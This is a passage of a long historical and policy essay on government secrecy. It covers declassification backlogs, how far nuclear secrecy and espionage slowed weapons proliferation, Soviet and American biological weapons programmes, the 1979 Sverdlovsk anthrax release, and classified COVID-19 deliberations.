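Deadlines have led to the declassification of more pages than anything else. In 2016, agencies reviewed about 102 million pages of historically valuable records, mostly because the records had reached their deadlines, and declassified 44 million, according to beSpacific. The word "automatic" in the rules is misleading if people still read the pages first and keep more than half of them closed. Governments also have a limited number of reviewers. In 2024, the equivalent of 1,384 full-time staff worked on declassification across all agencies, and more than a third of them handled FOIA requests.

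The Moynihan Commission went further, proposing a law that would end secrecy after ten years unless an agency justified keeping it. Officials would also have to weigh the public benefit of disclosure before classifying anything. That second requirement would have made reviewers include the missing $20,000 in their calculation, but Congress never passed the law.

Another reform targeted classification guides, because one bad entry can spread to thousands of documents. Agencies began the first government-wide review of their guides in the 2011 fiscal year, according to infoDOCKET's *NARA’s Information Security Oversight Office Releases 32nd Annual Report to the President* (2012), and must repeat it at least every five years. More than a decade later, ISOO examined nine guides and found problems in eight. Three gave no specific reasons for classification or left too much to the user's judgment,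 where the incentive to withhold does the most harm.

The appeals panel was supposed to teach agencies as well as correct them. But agencies have treated each ruling as applying to one document, so researchers have had to win the same argument repeatedly. The panel decided only 14 appeals in 2024, with about 1,200 waiting, and at that rate would need 86 years to decide them all. ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) announced new procedures in August 2026. Staff will look for cases that can settle many others, and agencies must confirm that they have written the panel's rulings into their guides. These changes address the main complaint, but another is harder to judge. More than half of the waiting cases exist because an agency missed a deadline, and the panel may now send these back to that agency, which could shrink the backlog quickly without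 releasing any documents.

Officials have also turned to software. By June 2024 the State Department had used AI to help review 450,000 old cables. Cohen counts a dozen or more separate projects like this across the government and considers the duplication very wasteful. Thomas worries about how his office would supervise an algorithm. Connelly's cables also suggest that a program trained on officials' past decisions will learn their excessive caution unless someone first corrects the examples.

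Reform from the top has stalled more than once. The National Security Council began to rewrite the rules in June 2022, but ISOO reports that two years of meetings had produced no new policy by the end of 2024. Carter Burwell, a vice chair of the declassification board, blamed political fights over classified papers found in the possession of current and former presidents. The bodies that press for change are also weak. A former ISOO director told the Senate in 2023 that the office's resources had declined, according to Government Executive's *Empowering a Small Federal Office Could Help Reform the Records Classification System* (2023). The declassification board was still asking Congress for stable funding in May 2026.

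## Did nuclear secrecy slow the spread of weapons?

Officials keep nuclear files closed mainly because they might help others build a bomb. If secrecy has delayed other countries' weapons by many years, that is a large benefit to weigh against its effect on public debate. Nobody can observe how weapons would have spread during the Cold War without secrecy, so the evidence comes from leaks, deliberate releases, one laboratory exercise and comparisons between national programmes.

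### Material and design

A country that wants a nuclear weapon needs fissile material (plutonium or highly enriched uranium) and a design that makes the material explode. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) write in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* that producing the material is the most difficult step. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie writes in *Knowing Machines* that 45,000 people were building the American plutonium reactors at Hanford at the peak of construction.

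A programme can work on material and design at the same time, so the bomb is ready when the slower of the two is. If the material takes *M* years and the design takes *D* years, the whole programme takes:

T = max(*M*, *D*)

Suppose the material for a bomb takes five years to produce and the design takes two. If secrecy adds a year to the design work, the designers finish after three years and wait two more for the material, so the bomb still takes five years. Secrecy would have to delay the design by more than three years to delay the bomb at all, whereas secrecy that adds a year to producing the material delays the bomb by a year.

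However, *M* is almost zero for someone who steals or buys finished material. The two years of design work then determine when the bomb is ready, so an extra year of it delays the bomb by a year. Design secrets therefore protect best against people who do not have to make their own material.

Design can also affect how long it takes to produce the material, because a more efficient bomb needs less of it. If a country spends four years building its plants and a fifth year producing enough material for a crude bomb, a design that needs half as much would save six months. Finally, a government may refuse to pay for plants until it believes that a bomb will work. Each year it spends in doubt delays the bomb by a year, because work on the design or the material has not yet begun.

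### What Hiroshima and the Smyth Report gave away

Before August 1945, several governments held back because they doubted that an atomic bomb could be built. MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* reports that Soviet intelligence knew of Western atomic research by September 1941, but the Soviet project stayed small until the United States had destroyed two cities. It then suddenly became an all-out programme, which MacKenzie attributes to the demonstration that the bomb worked and to fear of the West. The end of the war with Germany must also have freed people and money. Britain's test in 1952 later persuaded French officials that a country did not have to be a superpower to build a bomb, and China's test in 1964 made the same point to poorer countries. By using the bomb, the United States had revealed its most useful secret, which was that such a weapon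 could be built.

The US government released its technical history of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, on 12 August 1945, according to the Nuclear Museum. The physicist Henry Smyth wrote it for engineers and scientists who could explain the bomb to other citizens. General Groves expected newspapers to work out which methods of producing fissile material had succeeded, so he let Smyth describe these in outline but withheld the details. Some critics at the time argued that the outline was more important to withhold, because a rival needs it to know where to start and its engineers will find the details as they work.

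Soviet officials had the report translated quickly and read it closely. The army's first edition, of about 1,000 copies, included a sentence about an unforeseen problem with the reactors, which the Princeton University Press edition omitted a month later. The Russian translators worked mainly from the Princeton edition but restored the sentence, as the American physicist Arnold Kramish noticed in 1948. More importantly, the report and the documents from Soviet spies gave the Soviet team the confidence to pursue fewer methods in parallel than the Americans had. In the model's terms, this shortened the slower branch, the production of material.

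American physicists outside the project also built on the report. A group at the University of Pennsylvania held seminars to work out the physics behind it and submitted a book manuscript in 1946. A son of one member recalled in Princeton Alumni Weekly that security concerns delayed the book until 1948 and that officials persuaded the group to drop one sensitive topic. The group had evidently reached a subject that the report's censors had tried to keep secret.

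The publication of the Smyth Report, however, is a poor natural experiment. The Soviet Union had received a much more detailed description of the bomb two months earlier, so nobody can isolate what the published report added.

### How much time did espionage save?

In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed account of the plutonium bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, decided that copying the American design was safer than relying on his own team's.

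The Soviet Union still needed four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project. Khariton later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, because Soviet scientists had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. He had an interest in crediting Soviet scientists rather than spies, but the size of his staff supports his claim. Officials had asked him why the design laboratory needed as many as 70 people, and it eventually needed many times that number.

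Other estimates of the time that espionage saved are higher. In 1951 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded that spying had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, which implies a saving of two or three years. The second Soviet test, in September 1951, used a lighter and more powerful bomb that the team had designed itself. That date roughly fits Holloway's estimate, although work on the first bomb, which was a copy, must have helped with the second.

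The stolen design alone probably saved less time than these totals. Soviet plants did not have enough plutonium for a bomb until mid-1949, shortly before the test, so finishing the design much earlier would not have made the test happen sooner. Stolen information about how to make plutonium probably mattered more, because making the plutonium took longer than designing the bomb.

Britain offers a comparison because its team had direct experience as well as information. More than 20 British scientists, including Fuchs, had worked at Los Alamos. The American secrecy law of 1946 ended the collaboration, and they had left their written records behind, so they compiled a manual from memory and set out to copy the same bomb, which took them five years. Planners in 1944 had expected a postwar atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people, but by the start of 1952 the programme had over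 5,000 non-industrial staff, more than 1,000 of them working on weapons. Part of the delay came from rival government departments that would not release skilled staff, and part from a shortage of money for producing material. Secrecy also slowed the work, because the team had to repeat experiments whose results were in American files.

The dates below come from MacKenzie, who marks those for China, India and Israel as approximate. Israel is left out because whether the country ever conducted a test is uncertain.

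| Country | Programme began | First atomic bomb | Years taken | Years from first atomic to first hydrogen bomb | Knowledge of an earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | 7 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 4 | Stolen documents |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 5 | Scientists who had worked on it |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 8 | None known |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | 3 | Fragments of Soviet papers |
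| India | About 1964 | 1974 | 10 | None by 1995 | Unclear |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 | None | Unclear |

France took no longer than Britain to build a bomb, even though Britain had many people who had designed one before and France had none. This is evidence that keeping designs secret did not cause a large delay. But France had planned its plutonium reactors before it formally decided to build a weapon, so the five years counted from that decision understate how long the work took.

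### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, the Livermore laboratory began testing whether keeping weapon designs secret could stop a small country from building a nuclear bomb. Analysts worried about the spread of the bomb called the next, unknown nuclear power the "Nth country". The laboratory asked two young physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to act as that country's weapon designers. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The National Security Archive has published the records of the experiment that the government has released.

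The physicists had to design a weapon that would significantly affect a small nation's foreign relations, even if the nation built only a few. They could use only open publications, along with unclassified computing and other technical support from the laboratory. An informal committee supervised them, and they had to communicate with it in writing so that nobody could give them a hint through a facial expression. All three received clearances, because any weapon they invented would be classified as soon as they invented it.

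Dobson and Selden finished their design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, and submitted it to a "hypothetical test" the following April. James Frank, a Livermore weapons designer, later told Dobson that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb. The weapon was too large for a missile, but an aircraft or truck could have carried it. The two men then briefed the CIA, the State Department and other agencies. The government disclosed that the design had come from unclassified sources and had succeeded, but kept nearly everything else secret.

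In some respects the exercise was easier than a real programme. Frank did not think that just any three physicists could have succeeded, because these were in the top quarter of American doctoral graduates. They also had a well-stocked library and powerful computers. Their report listed possible security leaks inside the laboratory, though reviewers have deleted the details. But they chose the harder of the two types of bomb used in 1945, partly because it was a more interesting problem. Two Livermore critics remarked that a government might care more about quick results.

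The experiment's main limitation is that nobody had to produce or build anything. An appendix estimated that the plants for a small plutonium programme would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred employees. Those figures suggest that obtaining the material would have determined how quickly a country could build a bomb. By the mid-1960s, then, secrecy could not stop a capable state from producing a credible design for a first atomic bomb, but the experiment doesn't show how long that state would have needed to build a working one.

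### The *Progressive* case

The secret of the hydrogen bomb was supposed to be harder to discover. Dobson and his colleagues saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing. In 1979 Howard Morland, a journalist and activist with little training in physics, worked out its central idea for *The Progressive*, a political magazine. He interviewed weapons scientists and read encyclopedia articles, including one by Edward Teller, who had helped invent the weapon. As Wilson recounts, Morland's drawings were accurate enough that the government went to court to stop publication.

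Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred *The Progressive* from publishing the article. He accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought that it might help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster, and that a mistaken ruling in the magazine's favor could contribute to thermonuclear annihilation. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November.

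No rush to build hydrogen bombs followed Morland's article. Five of the seven countries in the table had already tested one by 1968. India claimed a test in 1998, which many outside experts doubt, and North Korea claimed one in 2017. Those dates are 19 and 38 years after the article, so secrecy was hardly all that had held the two countries back. But this is weak evidence that the secret was worthless, because countries without an atomic bomb could not have used it. It also doesn't show what would happen if a government published full engineering plans, since Morland described only the principle.

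The lawsuit also weakened the secrecy it was meant to protect. An unqualified author's drawings might have been wrong, but by suing, the government signaled to foreign readers that the drawings were worth studying.

### Skills that cannot be stolen on paper

A good design may take only three person-years, yet Britain needed a thousand people to copy one. MacKenzie and his colleague Graham Spinardi attributed the difference to tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, gives their definition of explicit knowledge as knowledge that can be put into words or symbols, and so stored and copied. A spy can steal explicit knowledge, but the engineers who receive it must still learn to make each part work.

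Pakistan's experience supports their argument. American officials believe that China gave Pakistan a proven bomb design in the early 1980s. Pakistani engineers still took several years to master it, and one American official reportedly said that having a recipe did not mean you could bake the cake at the first attempt. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, Dennis judges that the gift did little to speed Pakistan up, even though news reports suggest that it included enough enriched uranium for two bombs.

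Dennis also points to Livermore, where designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, yet their first two tests, in 1953, failed. But they had deliberately tried something new, so the failures are better evidence of how hard it is to invent a weapon than to copy one. Other countries' first tests all seem to have worked, which MacKenzie and Spinardi admit counts against the strongest version of their theory.

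They name other weaknesses. The American designers they interviewed may have exaggerated the importance of experience because they opposed a ban on nuclear testing. Engineers can now buy machines and software for tasks that once required unusual skill. Almost every programme also had to produce its own material, so the dates don't show how long design alone took.

By 1991, Iraqi scientists had searched the open literature thoroughly and bought much of the equipment they wanted from Western companies. But after about 15 years, they had neither enough material for a bomb nor a settled practical design. MacKenzie blames a shortage of skilled people, as well as Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

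Documents do not convey tacit knowledge, so stealing or withholding them affects a rival's progress less than officials expect. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower" that makes a programme fail more often, cost more and take longer, but does not stop it. Controls on whom scientists may work for might therefore slow the spread of weapons more than controls on what they may publish.

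### Why later programmes took longer

The political scientist Jacques Hymans found that later nuclear weapons programmes took longer and succeeded less often than early ones, even though nuclear knowledge had become much easier to find since the 1940s. All seven countries that launched dedicated weapons programmes before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average, he wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2012. Of ten that started later, three succeeded, six gave up and Iran's outcome was undecided. The three successes took about 17 years on average.

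Chance is an unlikely explanation. If the ten successes had fallen at random among the 17 programmes, all seven early ones would have succeeded only about six times in a thousand:

C(10,7) / C(17,7) = 120 / 19,448 ≈ 0.006

Hymans argues, according to a summary by the Center for Global Security Research (2015), that rulers in developing countries unintentionally sabotaged their own nuclear programmes by undermining their scientists' autonomy and professional spirit. A review of his book by the Carnegie Endowment (2013) gives the example of Iraq, where Hussein Kamel, a relative of Saddam Hussein, took over the programme in 1987. Kamel abruptly changed the method of enriching uranium, set impossible deadlines and relied on black-market suppliers, which exposed the work to foreign scrutiny.

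*The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans's later article, argues that if technical difficulty were decisive, the early programmes should have been slower than the later ones. But the two groups also differed in other ways. The early group included the world's leading industrial powers. Most later programmes had to hide from inspectors and foreign intelligence, and suppliers agreed in the 1970s to restrict exports of sensitive equipment. Secrecy and export controls could therefore have contributed to the slowdown. Hymans's figures do rule out the idea that the supply of public information determines how quickly programmes progress.

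By contrast, Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer and former State Department adviser, argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly every state could now build a basic gas centrifuge for enriching uranium without foreign help or controlled imports. He draws on the history of centrifuges in 20 countries and on formerly secret American and British studies. He found that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, and that access to technology stopped being a constraint in the 1970s and 1980s (Nextgov, *Expert*, 2014). According to MIT News, existing policies would not have prevented those developments.

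Kemp and Hymans can both be right. A country may build centrifuges to fuel power stations and never want a bomb, while a badly run weapons programme may fail with technology that others have mastered. In both accounts, a government's motives and competence matter more than secret information. If Kemp's dates are right, though, lack of access to enrichment technology did hold some countries back for two or three decades after the war. Secrecy was only one reason for this, along with cost and weak industry.

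### Help from governments and from A. Q. Khan

Statistical studies of foreign assistance give more support to controls. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, found that sensitive nuclear assistance was an important factor in which countries acquired weapons. According to the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, he defines such assistance as state-sponsored transfers of weapon designs, weapons-grade material or plants for making it. For example, France helped Israel from 1959 to 1965, and Israel had probably built its first weapon by 1967.

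Kroenig's result shows that help matters, but not which kind, because his measure combines designs with material and plants. The model suggests that material and plants save most of the time. There are also few cases to compare, and suppliers do not choose recipients at random. Kroenig argues in *Exporting the Bomb* that states assist countries that could constrain a common enemy. Such countries may have strong reasons to build a bomb even without help.

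Matthew Fuhrmann examined why states supply civilian nuclear technology in *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*. In a 2009 article, he argued that peaceful assistance, such as training and research reactors, makes recipients more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they face a military threat. If he is right, the open exchange of civilian expertise spreads some of the tacit knowledge that classified documents lack. But the link may also reflect selection, since a government that already has military plans may seek out civilian cooperation.

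Neither author measured secrecy itself. A state can keep its files closed to the public and still share them with an ally. One state's classification rules also do not bind another, so China could give away a weapon design however carefully the United States guarded its own.

Weapons technology has also spread through private betrayal. In the early 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company. He took classified centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers to Pakistan, where he helped to build the country's enrichment programme. Between 1987 and 2002 he and a network of businessmen passed the technology on to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The governments involved had relied on secrecy to protect the designs and on export licences to control the parts. A single employee breached the secrecy, and the network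 evaded the licensing by spreading its orders among workshops and dealers in several countries.

The results still depended on the buyer. Pakistan and North Korea built bombs. Libya bought equipment for a complete programme and surrendered it to the United States in 2003 and 2004 without having enriched a useful amount of uranium. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have operated what Khan had promised. Pakistan is therefore the clearest case in which stolen classified information helped a country build a weapon sooner, and that information was about producing fissile material, as the model would predict.

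### Which secrets bought time

Secrecy makes most sense for states when it covers enrichment. In the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission worried that West German and Dutch researchers were developing centrifuges in unclassified programmes (National Security Archive), and both countries agreed to classify the work. Advanced machines are still worth protecting even if Kemp is right about basic ones. By 2004 Urenco's best centrifuges were approaching a hundred times the output of its early models, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*. A country limited to early models needs either more time or far more machines, in a bigger plant that is harder to hide.

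Advanced weapon designs are a similar case. A bomb light enough for a missile threatens more people than one that needs a truck, and Iraqi designers struggled to make one that light. But the hydrogen bomb shows that secrecy may not protect a design for long. The Soviet Union, Britain and China each went from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb in three to five years, faster than the United States had.

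The risk of terrorism is the best argument for keeping even old designs secret. A group that had stolen its material would not have a long wait for it in which to work out a design, and could not risk a failed test. Experts disagree about how hard the task would be. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, warned in the 1970s that people with ordinary equipment could build a crude bomb, while Teller dismissed the idea as a myth. Taylor later signed a less alarming analysis, which stressed the range of specialists a group would need. Selden thought a terrorist group could succeed if it were "really technically savvy" and well resourced. Mackenzie and Spinardi concede that people willing to take shortcuts might assemble a crude device reasonably quickly. No group is known to have tried with real material, so nobody can say how much delay secrecy would cause. Yet the possible harm is so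 large that even a small delay or a slightly higher chance of failure could justify withholding the details.

The evidence supports only rough estimates:

| Secret | Time it probably bought | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| That an atomic bomb would work, before August 1945 | Unknown, because the war also held rivals back | Low |
| How to design a first atomic bomb, against a state making its own material | Between nothing and about two years | Moderate |
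| How to produce material, 1940s to 1970s | One to three years for the Soviet Union if the secret had held; perhaps longer for weaker industrial countries | Moderate for the Soviet Union, low for others |
| How to build basic centrifuges, since the 1980s | Little for most states | Moderate |
| How to build advanced centrifuges and missile warheads | Probably some years | Low |
| How to design a hydrogen bomb | A few years at most for a country that already had atomic bombs and could test | Moderate |
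| Design details, against a group with stolen material | Unknown, but potentially the whole delay | Low |

Wellerstein similarly told The National Interest, in *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?*, that it was not clear secrecy did much more than "slow things down a little bit". He preferred real constraints on building weapons. For example, guarding plutonium and enriched uranium blocks a state's slower route to a bomb and removes a terrorist's shortcut.

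All the secrets in the table concern how to make a weapon, so the delay gained by keeping them can't justify withholding the estimated death tolls of the 1961 war plan or the advisers' report on the hydrogen bomb.

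## Case reports from biology: secret weapons programmes and classified health decisions

Biological weapons raise the same questions as nuclear ones, but some can spread from person to person, and most of the relevant knowledge is civilian and published. Doctors, vaccine makers and university laboratories use the same skills and much of the same equipment as a weapons programme. The Atomic Energy Act makes American nuclear data secret from its creation, but no American law does this for biological facts, and inspectors have no rare material like plutonium to count. Governments have therefore mostly classified the existence and purpose of their programmes, not the science. Scientists have usually been the ones to decide whether to withhold a dangerous result, as in some influenza research or work towards mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules).

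States also use civilian science to hide biological weapons programmes. Davis (1999) reports in *Nuclear blindness* that Iraq first ran its programme inside an ostensibly civilian trade organization and later equipped a weapons factory from facilities such as vaccine plants. A satellite photograph cannot show what a fermenter is for, although building a biological weapon still takes tacit knowledge, as building a nuclear one does.

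### The American renunciation of 1969

In the 1960s the United States had a large offensive biological weapons programme, which could produce hundreds of tons of agent a month. Its details were secret, but enough people knew about the programme for opposition to form. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against developing biological weapons, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012). American use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam added to the pressure, as *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* recounts.

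Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for the review, and Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, recommended it to President Nixon, according to papers in the U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. Kissinger also consulted Meselson, a former Harvard colleague. On 30 October 1969, officials from the State Department, the Pentagon, the CIA, the arms control agency and the White House science office met to discuss the options. The minutes, the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), were not released until 2012, and parts are still deleted.

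Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would destroy its biological weapons and limit its research to defence. He warned that such weapons "may produce global epidemics and impair the health of future generations". A closed review had led a president to speak for humanity, including people not yet born, which critics of secrecy would not expect. But the review had also found that the weapons added little to American deterrence and that their spread would endanger the United States. The nation's interest therefore coincided with humanity's, whereas Truman had thought the two conflicted when his advisers warned him about the hydrogen bomb.

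The decision on toxins, the poisons that living things produce, shows more clearly how much outsiders mattered, because Nixon had left it open. The Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists a paper on toxin policy that Meselson circulated privately in January 1970. Nixon gave up toxin weapons soon afterwards. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview with Meselson, gives him sole credit. That is hard to verify, but the timing suggests he had some influence. Neither he nor the petitioners needed to know how the army made its weapons. Dennis Thompson proposed that citizens debate a type of policy without its operational details, and that approach worked here about as well as it could.

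### Biopreparat

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It had no formal system for checking compliance, according to The National Interest's *Anthrax Killed Dozens in Russia in 1979 (Thanks to a Secret Bioweapon)*. The Soviet Union signed the convention, then in 1973 and 1974 created Biopreparat, an organization that hid weapons work behind civilian biotechnology.

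Davis counts 52 Biopreparat sites and at least 50,000 employees, with perhaps 15,000 more people at the defence ministry's own facilities. Civilian work never made up much more than 15 per cent of the activity at any site. He considers the Soviet programme more secret than its nuclear counterpart and much cheaper. Planners intended anthrax for use behind the battlefield, and plague and smallpox, which are contagious, for attacks on cities. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and countries stopped vaccinating against it without their citizens knowing about the Soviet plans. Secrecy therefore hid a danger from people all over the world, who could not vote in the Soviet Union or request its files.

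American deception may have encouraged the Soviet programme. In the late 1960s the United States tried to make Soviet leaders believe it had a hidden biological programme, according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' review of a history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. They call this "a horrendous mistake" because it may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the American renunciation was false. The deception was probably not the main cause of the programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) also stresses the attraction of new biotechnology.

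Western governments were slow to notice the programme for reasons besides Soviet secrecy. After 1969 they closed intelligence desks and lost specialists, and many officials judged weapons by the size of the explosion, a habit that Davis calls "nuclear blindness". Davis had worked on the subject for British defence intelligence, so he had a professional reason to think it neglected. Still, *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the full scale of the programme became clear only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

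Kremlin papers published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show how Soviet officials reacted after the programme's first defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, reached Britain. In January 1990 the foreign ministry suggested exchanging some information with the Americans. Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that this would contradict the false Soviet claim never to have had biological weapons, and the foreign ministry withdrew the proposal the next day. In May the Politburo member who oversaw the arms industry sent President Gorbachev a misleading account of the programme, so secrecy had distorted what even the head of state knew.

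Britain and the United States also kept quiet in public. They protested privately in May 1990, and their experts secretly visited some of the sites in January 1991. Carnegie and Carson's defence of secrecy fits this episode fairly well, since discretion protected a source and helped to secure access. Even so, Soviet officials went on denying the programme, and Davis wrote in 1999 that Western experts had still not been able to visit the military sites. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* reports considerable uncertainty about how much of the programme Russia has dismantled.

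### The Sverdlovsk anthrax release, 1979

In April and May 1979, people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million in the Urals, died of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Émigrés reported an accident at a military laboratory, and American intelligence agencies came to agree with them.

The CIA asked Meselson to examine its evidence. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) reports that he doubted it, partly because most of the sources were second-hand, and that in 1988 he called the Soviet explanation "completely plausible". Nobody from outside could check, because the city was closed to foreigners. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president and the former Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk, said the KGB had admitted to him that military work was the cause. Meselson took a team to the city that June.

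The KGB had confiscated the hospital records. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, reconstructed the outbreak from family interviews, gravestones, pathologists' notes and a government list of victims. They mapped where 66 patients, including some survivors, had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty had probably spent their days or lived in a narrow strip running about four kilometres south from the military laboratory. Livestock had died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Five of the patients had entered the area only to attend army reserve classes that began on Monday 2 April. Weather records showed that the wind blew along the line for most of that day but rarely again that month. The team concluded that anthrax had escaped from the laboratory on 2 April.

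The team counted 66 dead. The government had compensated the families of 68 people, but the team excluded three whose preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and added one unidentified man. Soviet doctors had earlier reported 64 deaths. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* mentions witnesses who put the toll at about 105, and early émigré reports put it at a thousand. Because records are missing, the true toll may be somewhat higher than 66. A toll of a thousand is very unlikely, since the team found 66 graves in the part of the cemetery set aside for anthrax victims.

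Secrecy probably caused deaths. Doctors did not identify anthrax until 11 April, nine days after the release, and the patient data show that at least 41 of the 66 died after that date. Symptoms most often began nine or ten days after exposure, so an immediate warning would have given doctors time to treat many people before they fell ill. This assumes that the laboratory's staff knew what had escaped. That is uncertain, although people in the programme later said that maintenance workers had failed to replace a filter. Health officials distributed antibiotics and vaccine, but they also disinfected kitchens and confiscated meat, which did nothing about spores that people had already inhaled.

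The case partly supports Sissela Bok's argument that secrecy damages judgment. The intelligence analysts reached the right conclusion a decade before Meselson did. But they thought the later victims must have eaten bad meat, because the deaths continued for so long. His team explained those deaths with 1950s experiments showing that spores can stay in the lungs for weeks. The CIA had also counted the army's dominant role in the response as evidence, but the team found that soldiers took little part in the medical measures.

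The amount that escaped remained in dispute. The team estimated that it was between a few milligrams and nearly a gram, which defensive research could explain. American weapons specialists insisted that it was pounds, which would imply production for war.

Anthrax does not pass between people, so the release could not have started a pandemic. But the same institutions handled contagious agents under the same rules, and concealing a smallpox release would have endangered people far beyond one city.

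### Secret American defence projects

The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, describes three secret American projects that *The New York Times* revealed on 4 September 2001. A Pentagon agency had built a small germ factory from ordinary commercial parts and used it to make a harmless substitute for anthrax. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate an altered strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had developed. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb.

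The legal dispute was sharpest over the bomb. The Biological Weapons Convention lets states keep biological agents for protective purposes, but a separate clause bans weapons and delivery equipment designed for hostile use, with no stated exception for defence. Intelligence officials said the model had no fuse and could not have worked as a weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*. The White House called the work fully consistent with the treaty. Some government officials had argued that the tests amounted to developing a weapon. *United States biodefense international law and the problem of intent* describes a wide grey area between what the treaty permits and prohibits, and finds "threat assessment" projects like these less credibly defensive than work on detectors or filters.

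A defender who wants to know how an attack would work may have to make what an attacker would make. The difference then lies in the purpose, which outsiders judge partly by whether the work is open. Suppose a rival government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a country has an offensive programme. It assumes that all offensive work is secret and that a quarter of defensive work is. If it then discovers a secret laboratory, the probability rises to:

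0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.5

The numbers are invented, but they show why a secret project is most alarming in a country that does most of its defensive work openly, as the United States had done since 1969.

Lieutenant General Valentin Yevstigneyev defended the Sverdlovsk laboratory with the same kind of argument that the United States used to defend the CIA's bomb. In a 1998 interview that Wampler and Blanton quote, he said that a workshop there had copied American germ bombs only to learn how to assess an attack. Without the records, outsiders have little reason to believe one government over the other. Production capacity is some evidence of intent, though, because Biopreparat could produce far more than any test would need.

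Secrecy also weakened oversight at home. Former officials said that President Clinton had never been briefed on the projects and that the Pentagon had not told the White House about its factory. Weeks before the story appeared, the Bush administration had rejected a protocol to strengthen the convention. The Times reported that the protocol would have required the United States to declare whether and where it did defensive germ research. The Pentagon's spokeswoman denied that the secret projects had influenced the decision. American allies were privately angry, according to the Acronym Institute, but the attacks of 11 September came a week after the disclosure and overshadowed it. Letters containing anthrax then killed five Americans, which led the public to demand more biodefence rather than less secrecy.

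### Classified meetings in early 2020

Governments can also classify discussions about an ordinary public health emergency. In *White House told federal health agency to classify coronavirus deliberations*, Roston and Taylor (2020) reported for Reuters that the health department had held dozens of classified meetings on COVID-19 since mid-January. Four Trump administration officials told them that the National Security Council had ordered the secrecy. The meetings covered infections, quarantines and travel restrictions. Government experts without clearances could not attend, nor could a senior department lawyer who specialized in quarantine, so his advice came late.

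One official thought the meetings were classified to keep them small and prevent leaks. Another source had heard the subject was classified because it concerned China. Intelligence from inside China could justify closing part of a meeting, but hardly closing a discussion of American quarantine law. A spokesman for the council responded that it had insisted on "radical transparency" and that meetings of the coronavirus task force were unclassified, but he did not make clear which meetings he meant. Vice President Mike Pence took charge of the response in late February, and his press secretary said Pence had never asked for classified meetings.

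The Reuters sources were anonymous and would not describe the discussions, so their claim that secrecy hampered the response is hard to test. The basic science was open. Researchers had published the virus's genome in January, and scientists abroad could study it without an American clearance. Officials also had simpler ways to control information than classification. After a senior scientist at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention warned publicly that the virus would spread in the United States, the agency stopped holding public briefings on the pandemic for more than two months.

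### The fight over the origin records

Since 2020 the argument has moved to the origin of the virus that causes COVID-19. In 2023 Congress passed a law ordering the intelligence agencies to declassify what they knew about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a Chinese laboratory that studied bat coronaviruses, but much of the record stayed secret.

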